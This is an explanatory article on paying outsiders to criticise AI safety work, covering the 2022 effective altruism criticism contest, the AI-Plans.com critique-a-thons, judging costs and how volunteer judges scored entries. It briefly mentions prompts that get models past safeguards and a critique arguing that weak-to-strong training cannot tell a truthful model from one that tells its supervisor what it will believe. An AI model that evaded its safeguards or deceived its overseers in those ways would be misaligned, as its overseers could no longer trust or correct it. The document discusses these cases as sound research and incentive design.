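# Prizes for finding flaws in AI safety work: payouts, incentives and the pay of judges

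## Why anyone pays for criticism, and the ways to pay

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field's work is argument, including forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive, estimates of how likely a disaster is, and plans for making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, known as alignment plans. Some of it is engineering, such as the safeguards developers add to a model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. In the 2020s, several charities, research groups and AI companies began offering outsiders money to find mistakes in this work. The prizes ranged from $50 to $1.5 million, though nobody won the largest.

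Paying for criticism has a precedent in the software industry, where firms pay strangers who report security holes. It also draws on red teaming, which means looking for the strongest case against a plan, claim or system.

### Why useful criticism may be scarce

Suppose a researcher could spend two weeks checking a long forecast that many people rely on, tracing its sources and rebuilding its spreadsheet. If she found a serious error, everyone who would have acted on the forecast would benefit, and she would perhaps get a line of thanks. If she found nothing wrong, readers would still learn something useful, but she would get even less. Since she would do all the work and get little of the benefit, she will probably spend the two weeks on her own work instead. When most researchers reason this way, a field does less checking than it would be worth paying for.

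In *Announcing a contest*, the organisers Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) made this case and offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and a large source of money and people for AI safety. They expected good criticism to be "undersupplied relative to its real value", partly because checking someone else's facts brings little recognition and careful work with a narrow conclusion attracts less attention than a sweeping attack. They also argued that a company that sells a bad product eventually fails, whereas a charity can go on raising money without achieving its goals, because its donors are not the people it serves. And members of a movement hear mostly from one another, so each may underestimate how many colleagues share a doubt.

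Psychologists have made a similar complaint about science. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue that researchers discover most errors by coincidence and that peer review was never designed to catch them. They describe a project that pays people to find errors in published papers. Malte Elson, who leads the project, argued in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* that funders should pay for this work, because a flawed study loses them both the money they spent and the better project they could have backed instead. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used the same logic. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) said that better answers about AI could keep the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with that much money depending on a claim has a selfish reason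 to pay for criticism of it, even if nobody else does.

None of these authors measured the shortage of criticism. Their argument is more convincing for a check of a famous organisation's spreadsheet, which would mostly go unread without a subsidy, than for a sweeping attack on the organisation, which finds readers anyway. Vaintrob and colleagues granted that plenty of non-critical work is under-rewarded too, so the argument can't establish that criticism is the best use of the next dollar.

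In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries praised the dozens of new points among them but reported that most people made the same ones, some dating back to 2011. The judge left open whether EA had failed to respond to its critics, the critics hadn't read each other, or there is little about EA to criticize. If EA failed to respond, then paying for more criticism buys more repetition of points that nobody has acted on.

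### Contests, bounties and commissions

A critique contest awards prizes to the best criticisms of stated work or ideas submitted by a deadline. Suppose an institute publishes a plan for supervising a powerful AI system with several weaker ones, and offers $3,000 for the best criticisms it receives by 30 June. Four readers rank the 25 entries, and the top three authors share the money. The fourth-place author gets nothing, even if they found a real flaw.

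A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each flaw that meets a stated condition, without ranking the claimants. Suppose the same institute promises $200 for any wrong number in the plan's appendix. If three people each find a different wrong number in March, each collects $200, and so does a fourth person who finds another in November.

The organiser of a contest knows the total cost in advance but may end up paying for weak criticism, since the best of a poor batch may still win. With a bounty, the organiser knows what each payment buys but not how many payments there will be. Someone also has to define what counts as a flaw before seeing any. Contest judges can reward a kind of criticism that nobody had thought to describe, which matters a good deal when the organiser is worried about blind spots.

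Both leave the critic unsure of being paid. In a commission, the organiser picks a critic and pays a fee whatever the result, which removes that risk. When the EA organisers Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) asked for advice in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, John Halstead suggested in the comments that they pay named philosophers from outside the movement to criticise its core essays. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, warned that an author commissioned to write a critique has to stick with the negative conclusion even if the investigation leads elsewhere. The psychology project combines these forms of payment. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, its staff choose the papers and find suitable investigators, who receive a base fee plus an amount that rises with the severity of what they find.

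### What an organiser has to decide

The prize pool is the total money set aside for entrants, excluding the cost of running and judging the contest. Pools have varied widely. AI-Plans.com, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, began with $500 from a group called AI Safety Strategy, and a private donor later gave $2,000 for its second and third contests, according to *AI-Plans.com* on Manifund, a site where small projects ask for funding. The ERROR project started with 250,000 Swiss francs, according to George Washington University's *European Academics Seeking Investigators* (2024). Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grant-making foundation, planned to divide $225,000 among six essays about AI. The Future Fund offered far more because it wanted quick answers and a decisive test of prizes as a way to give money away.

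The prize split is the rule that divides the pool among places or tiers. Manifund's *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $300 Prize Fund Proposal* lists the prizes offered in the first AI-Plans.com contest: $200, $125 and $75 for the top three places, and $50 for each of two honourable mentions. The winner's share was 40% of the pool, and everyone below fifth place got nothing. An organiser could instead pay many small, equal prizes, and economists have modelled how that choice changes the effort people put in.

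A prize pool may be fixed or able to grow. The EA organisers planned to give out $100,000 and reserved the right to exceed it if the entries were good enough. A bounty grows with the number of flaws found. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 for each error a reader finds in the forecasting non-profit's work, which includes AI 2027, a scenario of the near future. More careless work makes the non-profit owe more, which strengthens its promise of quality but makes budgeting harder. The Future Fund limited its exposure by allowing at most one award in each of its largest prize categories.

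Organisers also have to define what counts as a flaw, and small differences in wording matter. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* listed five standards: accuracy, precision, communication, evidence and novelty. The EA organisers asked roughly how far a piece had changed the judge's mind about something important. A correct and original but unimportant point can meet the five standards. It would earn little under the EA question, but so might a true and important criticism that the judge is too stubborn to accept.

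Ardenlk, commenting on the pre-announcement, warned that rewarding only negative findings would give an author who began unsure about a claim a reason to end up against it. In response, the organisers agreed to reward entries that checked a piece of work and found it sound. ERROR goes further and pays the original authors when their papers prove reliable. The change to the EA contest seems to have only partly worked, since the judge who read 170 entries thought the contest had still led people to present mild disagreements and suggested improvements as capital-C Criticisms. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* welcomed the money but urged readers to ask what the announcement indicated would go unrewarded. The same question applies to any set of criteria, because entrants read criteria as a description of what the organiser wants to hear.

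An organiser must also decide how many wrong criticisms to tolerate. Sophia, another commenter on the pre-announcement, argued that a critique which would matter greatly if true has some value even if its assumptions have only a 30% chance of holding, provided the author states them clearly enough for someone to test.

Choosing judges is hard because the people whose work is criticized know it best but also have the most reason to dismiss the criticism. They may do so without realizing it, since, as Chris Leong observed in the same discussion, the more strongly you disagree with someone, the more their criticism looks like bad faith. The Future Fund judged its own prize because it wanted to improve its own beliefs. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, would review some of the entries and could recommend prizes that the fund had failed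 to give. AI-Plans.com guards against a different bias by removing names from entries so that judges see only the critique, according to its *AI-Plans.com* page on Manifund.

Finally, schemes differ in whether the criticised authors take part. ERROR examines a paper only with its authors' agreement, and they commit in advance to act on its recommendations where needed. This makes a correction more likely, but the papers examined may come from unusually careful people, since authors with something to hide can decline. Two early participants, Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel, argued in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that their field should attach less stigma to mistakes, and a scheme that requires authors' consent depends on that. In the first AI-Plans.com contest, participants worked in pairs, with one arguing for a suggested weakness in a plan and the other standing in for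 the author by arguing against it.

### The second budget

Prize money is the visible cost. The other is the judging cost, which is the number of entries, times the readings each entry gets, times the hours per reading, times the hourly value of a judge's time. In symbols,

C = n × r × h × w

where n is entries, r readings per entry, h hours per reading and w the hourly value. The cost exists whether or not anyone pays it. If the judges are volunteers, they bear it themselves.

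The time judges spend can be worth more than the prizes. In a hypothetical contest with 40 entries, each read twice for half an hour by people whose time is worth $60 an hour, judging would cost 40 × 2 × 0.5 × $60 = $2,400. If the prize pool were $500, the judges would be giving almost five times what the entrants receive.

The prize and judging budgets are also linked, because a bigger prize pool draws more entries. Patrick Levermore's *AI Safety Bounties* (2023), a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that ordinary software bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. If that rate held for critiques and each participant sent one entry, every extra $50 in prizes would add $60 in judging costs on the invented figures above. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from a different field. Still, an organiser who doubles the prize pool without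 adding judges should expect the panel to be overworked.

When a commenter on his funding request suggested a larger prize pool, Kabir Kumar, the founder of AI-Plans.com, replied that at some point it might make more sense to pay the researchers who were judging. After the contest had produced more than 40 critiques, Kumar was still appealing, in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*, for people to help assess the final 11. The Future Fund proposed not to read everything, and to rely on researchers it trusted to flag what deserved attention. This saves time but disadvantages entrants whom none of those researchers know.

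### Why a critique is harder to judge than a bug

A good report of a software bug lists steps that an engineer can follow to see whether the program crashes. One competent person can often do this in an afternoon, and a second would reach the same verdict.

Suppose a plan would keep an advanced AI system honest by having other AI systems check its reasoning, and a critic objects that the checkers will share its blind spots. If the advanced system does not exist yet, nobody can test the objection, so a judge has to decide whether it is plausible, and specialists who have spent years on such questions disagree. Several central problems of alignment also lack definitions precise enough to grade an answer against. This lowers judge agreement, meaning how closely different judges score the same entry, and raises nearly every term in the formula. Each entry needs more readings because one opinion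 settles little, each reading takes longer, and the few people qualified to judge are expensive to hire.

Some flaws in AI safety work can be tested almost like software bugs, such as a wrong figure in a forecast or a prompt that reliably gets a model past its safeguards. Levermore suggested larger prizes where success can be tested. He favoured having an independent body define a dangerous capability in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who demonstrates it. For open competitions that a panel judges subjectively, he suggested no more than $10,000 a prize. He expected developers to have more trouble quickly fixing even testable flaws than ordinary bugs. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 under its Safety Bug Bounty, for instance when its products perform a forbidden action at scale, and up to $100,000 for conventional security holes, as Tom Quinn reported for the trade outlet DIGIT.

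The main cases span this whole range, from disputed philosophy to flaws that anyone can reproduce.

| Year | Scheme and funder | Sum offered | What people were to criticise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EA criticism contest; FTX Future Fund | $100,000 planned | Ideas and organisations of effective altruism | Vaintrob and colleagues |
| 2022 | AI Worldview Prize; FTX Future Fund | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize; payment very unlikely after FTX's bankruptcy | The fund's beliefs about AI | Beckstead and colleagues |
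| 2023 | AI Worldviews Contest; Open Philanthropy | $225,000 for six entries | The foundation's views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is | Open Philanthropy |
| From 2023 | AI-Plans.com critique-a-thons; AI Safety Strategy, then a private donor | $500, then $2,000 for two more contests | Alignment plans | Manifund |
| 2024 | ERROR; run from the University of Bern | 250,000 Swiss francs to start | Published research, beginning with psychology | George Washington University |
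| 2025 | AI 2027 bounties; AI Futures Project | $100 per error; at least $250 for changing an important forecast; $2,500 for a rival scenario | The AI 2027 scenario | AI Futures Project |
| By 2026 | Safety Bug Bounty; OpenAI | Up to $7,500 per flaw | The safety of OpenAI's products, especially its agents | Quinn |

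## The AI-Plans critique-a-thons: small prizes and volunteer judges

AI-Plans.com held three critique contests in the second half of 2023 and offered a total of $2,500 in prizes. Its founder, Kabir Kumar, wanted the site to show every alignment plan beside the criticisms people had made of it. Visitors vote on the criticisms, and votes from people with a good record on the site count for more. A plan's score is the total for the criticisms that name a strength, minus the total for those that name a weakness. In a January 2024 funding request, AI-Plans argued that this should work because writing a critique is easier than developing a plan, and voting on a critique is easier still, so a large crowd of newcomers could help sort the work of a few experts.

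Judging critiques seems to have been harder than that reasoning implies. Kumar had to appeal publicly for judges, and the well-known researchers he later recruited disagreed about what a good critique is.

In the AI-Plans site's first funding proposal, *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, Kumar planned monthly cash awards for the best-scoring plan and the most successful critics. He thought an unclaimed prize would suggest that nobody could produce a plan with fewer holes. Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that enough people would ever use such a site and declined to fund it from his own budget. He suggested that Kumar instead post criticisms of individual plans on a forum. Kumar then asked for much less money, to cover the prizes for a single ten-day contest, and Chen approved the request.

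### Ten days in August

The first contest began on 1 August 2023. According to AI-Plans' schedule on Manifund, participants spent the first two days listing ways an alignment plan can fail, using published research and their own ideas. Over the next two days, each participant chose a few plans and labelled each one with up to five of the listed vulnerabilities. They had to point to evidence in the plan and state their confidence in each label as a percentage.

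Participants then argued in pairs for four days, with one partner defending a vulnerability label and the other questioning it. The label might be "the checker can be fooled", applied at 70% confidence to a plan that relies on one AI system to check another's answers. Partners swapped sides on the second day, and participants changed partners on the fourth. During the last two days, participants reviewed their partners' reasoning for faulty logic, doubtful assumptions and missing evidence. The organisers then allowed a week for judging.

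This design made the entrants do some of the judges' work, because every objection had to survive a hostile reading before it reached the panel. More than 40 critiques became 11 finished ones. The list of vulnerabilities was also useful in itself. Kumar, who was not a neutral source, reported that several people had asked why nobody had made one before.

AI-Plans defined five judging criteria. Accuracy meant representing the plan correctly. Precision meant making an exact argument that someone could assess or refute, and good communication meant writing concisely with little specialist language. For evidence, judges were to prefer logic and objective facts to speculation. Novelty meant raising issues that others had not covered. None of the criteria measured how much the flaw would matter if it were real, and that omission caused trouble in December.

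For the second contest, in September, AI-Plans kept most of this structure but asked participants to list and argue about strengths as well as vulnerabilities, so an entrant no longer had to find fault to win. Each pair also had to summarize the position it reached after arguing both sides, and the judges got two weeks instead of one.

The December contest was shorter. Participants could add critiques to the site until 16 December, then had two days to argue in pairs and write up the result. In the announcement, AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, Kumar explained that by swapping sides, a newcomer facing a better-informed opponent could use the opponent's points the next day and see the counter-arguments.

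### The money

| Contest (2023) | Pool | Division | Source of the money | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | $500 | $200, $125, $75, $50, $50 | AI Safety Strategy | Over 40 |
| September | $1,000 | $400, $250, $150, $100, $100 | Private donor | Over 70 |
| December | $1,000 | Write-ups: $400, $250, $150. Most critiques added: $100, $60, $40 | Private donor | 15 judged write-ups |

The September prizes were double the August ones, so the winner's share stayed at 40% of the pool. In December the organisers dropped the two honourable mentions and offered the same $200 to the three people who added the most critiques to the site. The only check on quality was that critiques voted into a negative score did not count.

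The first $500 went through Manifund. The transaction list on Kumar's Manifund profile shows it coming in for the contest and going out again, followed by donations of $5,000 and $370 to the AI-Plans site. The private donor gave £4,000, or about $5,000, of which $2,000 was for prizes and the rest went on developing the site. The $5,000 on Manifund may be the same gift, but AI-Plans did not name the donor.

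Submissions rose by about 75% when the prize pool doubled, and AI-Plans cited this rise when it asked for another $10,000. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the money, because in September people could also submit strengths and more of them had heard of the site. The submissions may also have come from only a few people. A participant in the previous contest urged readers of the December announcement to enter, saying that engagement had been very low and there was easy money to be made. The December results support this, since only eight individuals or pairs wrote the 15 judged critiques and there were three prizes.

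Kumar was raising the first $500 when he remarked that it might make more sense to pay the judges. He had already told the commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, that at least 13 people had joined with no prize, and that he wanted to maximise the chance of having one.

His evidence was weaker than it sounds, because the contest announcement had already proposed a $500 prize fund and linked to the appeal for it. The 13 had probably joined in the hope of a prize, even though nobody had yet paid for one. Still, ten people had signed up within hours of the announcement, and the number later reached 20, which suggests that entrants were easier to find than judges. Economists have studied how much extra effort a larger prize produces, both in theory and in experiments.

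### Who judged, and whether anyone paid them

Most of the first judges came from Kumar's own circle. He planned to judge entries himself, alongside DragonGod (the pseudonym of a master's student in theoretical computer science), members of his team and a few alignment researchers. One of those researchers was Jonathan Ng, who worked independently and had joined Kumar's team. Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed to judge after Kumar had posted the funding request.

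That was not enough, so Kumar publicly appealed for more judges, thanking Park, some independent researchers and Aishwarya G, who taught a course on AI governance, for their help so far. Kumar set no minimum qualification and offered no fee.

By December the panel was much more distinguished. It included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about whether humanity will survive advanced AI, and Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher who shares the organiser's surname. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit of the French organisation EffiSciences, also judged, as did Park and an anonymous researcher from a major AI laboratory. AI-Plans had announced that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would judge communication, but the published results do not list him as a judge.

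No public record shows that AI-Plans ever paid any of these judges, and its budgets suggest that it didn't. The first proposal for the site included money for a developer, a tester, moderators, a lawyer, a team of critics and a prize fund. The January 2024 request was for staff pay and prizes, and the $10,000 request was for developers, outreach and prizes. None of the three lists judges. Even the organisers were often unpaid. A 2025 AI-Plans working document, *Sponsorships*, describes the 11 people then running its research programme as "all volunteers". Paying for the 44 readings that produced scores in December would have cost $1,320, more than the prize pool, at the half-hour per reading and $60 an hour assumed earlier.

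Besides scores, the judges gave AI-Plans, a small organisation with little money, some credibility, apparently without being paid. Chen, supporting the January 2024 request, said he liked some of the judges chosen for December. When Katalina, who was organising a later event with AI-Plans, had to vouch for the group, she named Soares, Ramana Kumar and Segerie.

### One critique, four readings

In December the judges scored 15 critiques of eight papers and proposals. AI-Plans published every score and most of the judges' comments, which very few contests do, so outsiders can see how much the judges agreed.

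Third prize went to Momom2 and AIPanic for their critique of a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation that OpenAI had published that month. OpenAI tested a method in which a smaller AI model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. The smaller model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Momom2 and AIPanic praised the paper's clarity and its experiments, but complained that its tests were inadequate, especially one based on chess, and that the models had probably seen some of the test material during training. They concluded that the results justified further research but did not amount to a solution.

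| Judge | Accuracy | Communication | Overall rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | 9 | 9 | none | none |
| Segerie | 7 | 7 | none | Shared the analysis, apart from minor quibbles |
| Anonymous judge | 4 | 6 | none | Far too pessimistic |
| Soares | none | none | 2 | Wrong about chess; missed the key criticisms |

Ramana Kumar gave the critique 9 for accuracy, meaning that it was nearly all correct, while Soares gave it 2 overall, meaning that it was not much use. The two scores are compatible, because a correct critique can be of little use. Soares wanted to know whether the method would help to stop a powerful AI from killing everyone, which of the hard problems it might solve, and whether the paper's authors seemed aware of those problems. He would have given a complaint about a chess test a low rating even if he had agreed with it, and he thought it was mistaken.

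The three accuracy scores are on the same scale, so the gap between 9 and 4 is a real disagreement. The anonymous judge's comment explains the low score. This judge was impressed that the larger model had not simply copied the smaller one's errors, and thought the critics had given that result too little weight. AI-Plans had defined accuracy in August as representing the plan correctly, but the judge objected to the critics' conclusion and did not accuse them of misrepresenting anything. Segerie used the scale in a similar way, giving another critique 3 for accuracy because its writers had not recognised that the paper was innovative. When judges treat accuracy as agreement with their own opinion of a paper, their scores will differ as much as their opinions do.

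Soares also ranked the entries differently from the other judges. A participant called Tetraspace had criticised the same OpenAI paper on other grounds, arguing that if the smaller model can always check whether a statement is true, a larger model that reports the truth will give the same answers as one that reports whatever its supervisor will believe, so the training cannot distinguish them. The two would differ only on questions too hard for the supervisor, which are the ones that matter. Segerie found this entry badly written and gave it 4.5 for accuracy, below the 7 he had given its rival. The anonymous judge also scored it lower, giving it 2 and the rival 4. Soares gave it 3 and the rival 2, because its author was at least trying to reach the deeper problem.

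Judges who used the same scale agreed more closely than this one paper suggests. Park and Segerie both scored seven critiques for accuracy, and their scores were within 2.5 points of each other on six. On the seventh, an entry about simulated agents that follow pointless rules, Park gave 9 and Segerie 4. They also disagreed about how well one long entry communicated its ideas. Park gave it 9 and called it very comprehensive, while Segerie gave it 4 for having too many bullet points.

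A middling score could also hide false or ungrounded claims. The anonymous judge gave the winning entry 5 for accuracy, explaining that several of its claims were false or ungrounded and deserved 0, but that it also contained a lot of useful information. An author who saw only the 5 would not know that some claims needed to be removed.

### From scores to prizes

AI-Plans ranked the critiques by mean score. All 15 published means fit a simple rule: add up every number the critique received, whatever it measured, and divide by how many numbers there were. For the critique by Momom2 and AIPanic this gives

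(9 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 6 + 2) / 7 = 44 / 7 ≈ 6.286.

Under the rule, a point for clear writing counts as much as a point for being right. A judge who gave two numbers also has twice the weight of Soares, who usually gave one. If the four judges had counted equally, the mean would have been 5.75.

A bigger problem was that different judges read different entries. Soares scored 14 of the 15 and gave them an average of 2.5. Ramana Kumar scored five and the anonymous judge three. Only the winning critique, Lorenzo Venieri's account of a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences, received scores from all five judges. Venieri also wrote the one critique that Soares did not score. It averaged 6.125, but a score of 2 from Soares would have lowered that to 5.3.

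Soares's low scores affected some participants more than others and decided the top places. He gave his highest mark, a 5, to two critiques, which finished first and second with means of 7.5 and 6.9. Without his scores, first place would have gone to a participant called Alvin, who had argued that a mathematical proof of an AI's safety can't cover everything that happens in the physical world. Segerie gave that entry 8.5 and 8. Soares gave it 0 because he thought the right objection was that no provable statement about a capable AI program would convince us that it was safe. Park declined to score the entry because one of the authors it criticized was his mentor. That left two judges, and Soares's 0 brought the mean down to 5.5.

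Judges can favour critics who share their view of the problem even when names are removed from the entries. An organiser could reduce this bias by having every judge read every entry, or by adjusting for how harshly each judge scores. The first option would have required 75 readings instead of 44, and the judges were volunteers.

The third prize, worth $150, doesn't fit the published figures. AI-Plans awarded it to Momom2 and AIPanic for the third-highest mean, 6.286, but two other critiques by Alvin, both of a paper on giving AI agents safer incentives, had means of 6.7 and 6.4. Averaging all of a contestant's entries would not explain the award, since Alvin's four averaged 5.6 and the winners' two averaged about 5.2. The organisers either applied a rule they did not publish or made a mistake.

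Soares's comments also raise doubt about whether this format could produce the kind of critique he wanted. He repeatedly called entries shallow. He said a compelling critique of the paper on safer incentives would either find clever holes in the approach or show by careful reasoning that there were none. That is a research project, but participants had two days for discussion and writing. If they were all equally good, each had a one-in-eight chance of winning $400. Someone able to do what Soares described could find better-paid work, so the organisers mostly attracted people who were learning. For them, a few lines of criticism from Soares may have been more valuable than the prize, and AI-Plans advertised feedback from expert judges as a benefit of taking part.

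### Whether anyone changed a plan

In the December announcement on the EA Forum, AI-Plans promised to send the main findings to the researchers whose plans were being critiqued, to help them improve the plans. The site also lets an author pick critiques to address and post a new version of the plan. AI-Plans reported interest from researchers at several laboratories and universities, and said some had found useful papers on the site. It did not report that any author had revised a plan because of a contest, and no author seems to have said so publicly.

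The critiqued work was unlikely to be revised. Most of the targets were finished papers from large laboratories, one of them five years old, and their authors had not asked for criticism or agreed to respond to it. The ERROR project, by comparison, gets authors' agreement before it begins. One exception was Cyborgism, a proposal for combining human researchers with AI tools. NicholasKees and janus won second prize in December for a critique of it, and AI-Plans also lists them as its authors. If the listing is correct, they won $250 for criticising their own work. A contest that invited authors to do this would at least get the criticism to someone able to act on it.

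### After the third contest

AI-Plans described its critique-a-thons as a bimonthly event and invited people to judge the next one, but there is no public record of a fourth. Kumar posts as Iknownothing on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The next event listed there after the December results is an AI Law-a-Thon, a set of debates and workshops for lawyers and others. AI-Plans gave no public reason for the change.

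AI-Plans' later events asked people to build things, which are easier to judge than critiques of plans. *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* invited programmers to spend a week in January and February 2025 making tests of how well AI systems follow the values their designers intend. It again asked for judges, as well as mentors and sponsors. A team from a second hackathon that spring turned its project into a paper accepted at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

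In August 2025 AI-Plans moved on to a five-week research programme, announced in *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*. AI-Plans promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and 298 people signed up. Kumar later said that the marketing had worked fairly well but that he had run the programme extremely badly. It began two weeks late because he had massively underestimated how long the feedback would take. He wrote that next time he would give feedback to at most 100 people, the first 50 for free and another 50 for $10 each.

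## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest: $120,000 for 31 entries

In June 2022, fourteen months before the first AI-Plans contest, three organisers opened the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. It awarded $120,000, 48 times what AI-Plans offered across its three contests. Entrants could criticise anything connected with effective altruism, including its philosophy, charities, social habits and work on AI risk. The FTX Future Fund provided the money, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement and runs its main online forum, helped to coordinate the judges.

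Because AI was only one of many permitted subjects, most winners wrote about something else. Two of the ten largest awards went to work on AI.

### The rules

Vaintrob and colleagues set aside $100,000 and announced three tiers of prizes: $20,000 for winners, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions. They didn't say how many prizes each tier would have. They also said they might give a separate $100,000 to outstanding work that looked likely to change the movement's course very significantly. The deadline was 1 September, and people could enter anything they had written since late March, when the organisers first suggested the idea.

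Some of the rules were meant to bring in outsiders. Anyone who referred another person's work would get 5% of its prize if they were the first to refer it and the author hadn't entered it. Referring a critique from an obscure blog that went on to win $20,000 would therefore earn $1,000, the same as an honourable mention. People who couldn't afford to work unpaid on a large project could ask for help finding funding in advance, and the organisers would deduct any money they had provided from a later prize.

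Besides asking how far a piece had changed a judge's mind, the organisers looked for seven virtues, though an entry didn't need all of them to win. In March, Lizka and colleagues had said that an ideal entry would be critical, important, novel and constructive. By June the organisers had also asked entrants to be open about their methods and how confident they were, to know the existing replies to their argument, and to concentrate on a few specific claims.

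### Who won

The organisers received 341 submissions and gave prizes to 31, or about 9%. They disqualified about 45, mostly because they were written too early, so about 10.5% of eligible entries won. Around 60 entries became finalists, and roughly half of those won.

| Tier | Winning entries | Prize | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, by three authors | $20,000 each for two entries; $25,000 for a pair | $65,000 | 54% |
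| Second | 7 | $5,000 | $35,000 | 29% |
| Honourable mention | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 | 17% |

Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, wrote the pair. In the first post, he rebuilt the spreadsheet that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities. The second was about how to handle uncertainty in such models. Because the two posts overlapped, the organisers paid him one top prize and one second prize. Three people took more than half the money, while most winners got $1,000 each. Nobody won the extra $100,000.

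The prizes average about $350 across all 341 submissions, which is poor pay for rebuilding a complex model. One entrant later wrote that he had never expected any money and had mainly needed a deadline. He thought the prizewinners could have earned more doing something else.

Prizes weren't proportional to the amount of money a critique could redirect. One of the $1,000 entries argued that GiveWell hadn't accounted enough for how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that accounting for this would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that doing so earlier would have moved between $2 million and $8 million in grants, at least 2,000 times the prize. The panel had a reason for caution, since the entrants' method may have exaggerated the fading. But the judges gave Bates $25,000 even though they also doubted that his findings should change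 any of GiveWell's recommendations. They admired his thoroughness and how much others could learn from his methods.

### How the panel chose

The panel began with ten people, including employees of CEA and Open Philanthropy, two PhD students in AI and a pseudonymous blogger. One stepped down, and the organisers recruited two more, Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai, because there were so many submissions. When an entry was too technical for the panel, the organisers tried to find an outside expert.

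Each of the 341 submissions received votes from at least two panelists, and the panel cast nearly 800 votes in total. The first two votes on each entry account for 682, so fewer than 120 were third or later votes. The panel concentrated these on the likely winners. Every entry that won a top or second prize received at least four votes, but some honourable mentions received only two. The average was about 2.3 votes per entry, compared with 2.9 readings per critique in the December AI-Plans contest.

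Tsai and Gavin Leech, a PhD student who founded a research consultancy, together gave more than a quarter of the scores. An entry's chances therefore depended partly on whether either of them scored it, and how highly.

No panelist could veto a winner. At AI-Plans, a single 0 from Nate Soares sank an entry that another judge rated above 8. The EA organisers wanted to avoid such outcomes for challenges to the movement's basic framework, because such a challenge may be very important if it is right, and judges will often disagree about whether it is. They let some pieces win that a few panelists strongly supported and others opposed. This suits a search for blind spots, but it also means that a prize was not an endorsement by the whole panel, as the organisers noted.

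The organisers never published the scores, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the judges agreed, as they can for AI-Plans. The organisers reported that several disagreements remained unresolved, and that they trusted their comparisons of similar entries more than those of, say, a spreadsheet audit and a work of moral philosophy.

Panelists recused themselves from judging entries that criticised an organisation they belonged to. The rule mattered most for a long critique of CEA, which employed or had other ties to several panelists. That critique won $5,000, as did Nuño Sempere's criticism of Open Philanthropy's $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was on the panel.

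The panelists appear to have been unpaid. Vaintrob and colleagues explained who was providing the prizes and coordinating the judges, but mentioned no fee for judging. The organisers didn't mention one when they announced the results either. The CEA employees may have judged during working hours. At the half hour per reading and $60 an hour assumed earlier, 800 readings would have cost $24,000, a fifth of the prize money. Many of these essays take longer than half an hour to read.

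Entrants who lost learned very little. The organisers didn't plan to contact them, and kept the list of finalists private because they hadn't checked those entries carefully enough to recommend them. One entrant doubted that anyone had read his submission, because only one of the two typos he had pointed out on an EA website had been corrected.

### Lin's review of Biological Anchors

Jennifer Lin won the biggest prize for criticism of AI safety work, $20,000 for a review of Biological Anchors. That report, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecasts when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. By 2022, many people in the movement relied on the forecast when planning their work.

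Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Some of her estimates are based on what it would take to train an artificial neural network comparable in power to the human brain. Another is based on all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed during evolution. That figure is enormous and can serve as an upper bound. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so engineers with as much computation ought to be able to produce it too.

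Lin questioned whether the kinds of algorithm available at the time would ever become transformative, however much computation they had. She examined an argument based on the universal approximation theorem, a mathematical result that a large enough network of a simple kind can represent almost any function. She replied that a network may be able to represent a function without being able to learn it. For example, one of these networks trained on sums of numbers up to a certain length can fail on longer numbers, even though some setting of its internal values would get them right. Lin drew on theoretical work suggesting that, in practice, such networks learn only a limited class of solutions, none of which needs a working memory.

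A reader named Charles objected that Lin had analysed only feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output. Researchers already had other designs that handled text and other sequences far better. Lin fully agreed, and said she had only wanted to show that the theorem gives no positive evidence for transformative AI, and to give an example of how someone might prove a limit for other designs. It was also unclear whether this part of the review applied to Cotra's report, because a quick search of the report found no mention of the theorem.

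Lin's objection to the evolutionary ceiling seems stronger. To repeat evolution's search on a computer, you'd first have to specify a set of possible designs that contains one that works, and the search would have to be able to find it in a reasonable time. Nobody knows how to specify such a set. Without that knowledge, the amount of computation that evolution used doesn't put an upper limit on what engineers would need. Charles replied that engineers wouldn't imitate biology so literally and could take shortcuts that make the search much faster. That may be true, but it's a separate reason for optimism and doesn't answer Lin's objection to the argument from evolution.

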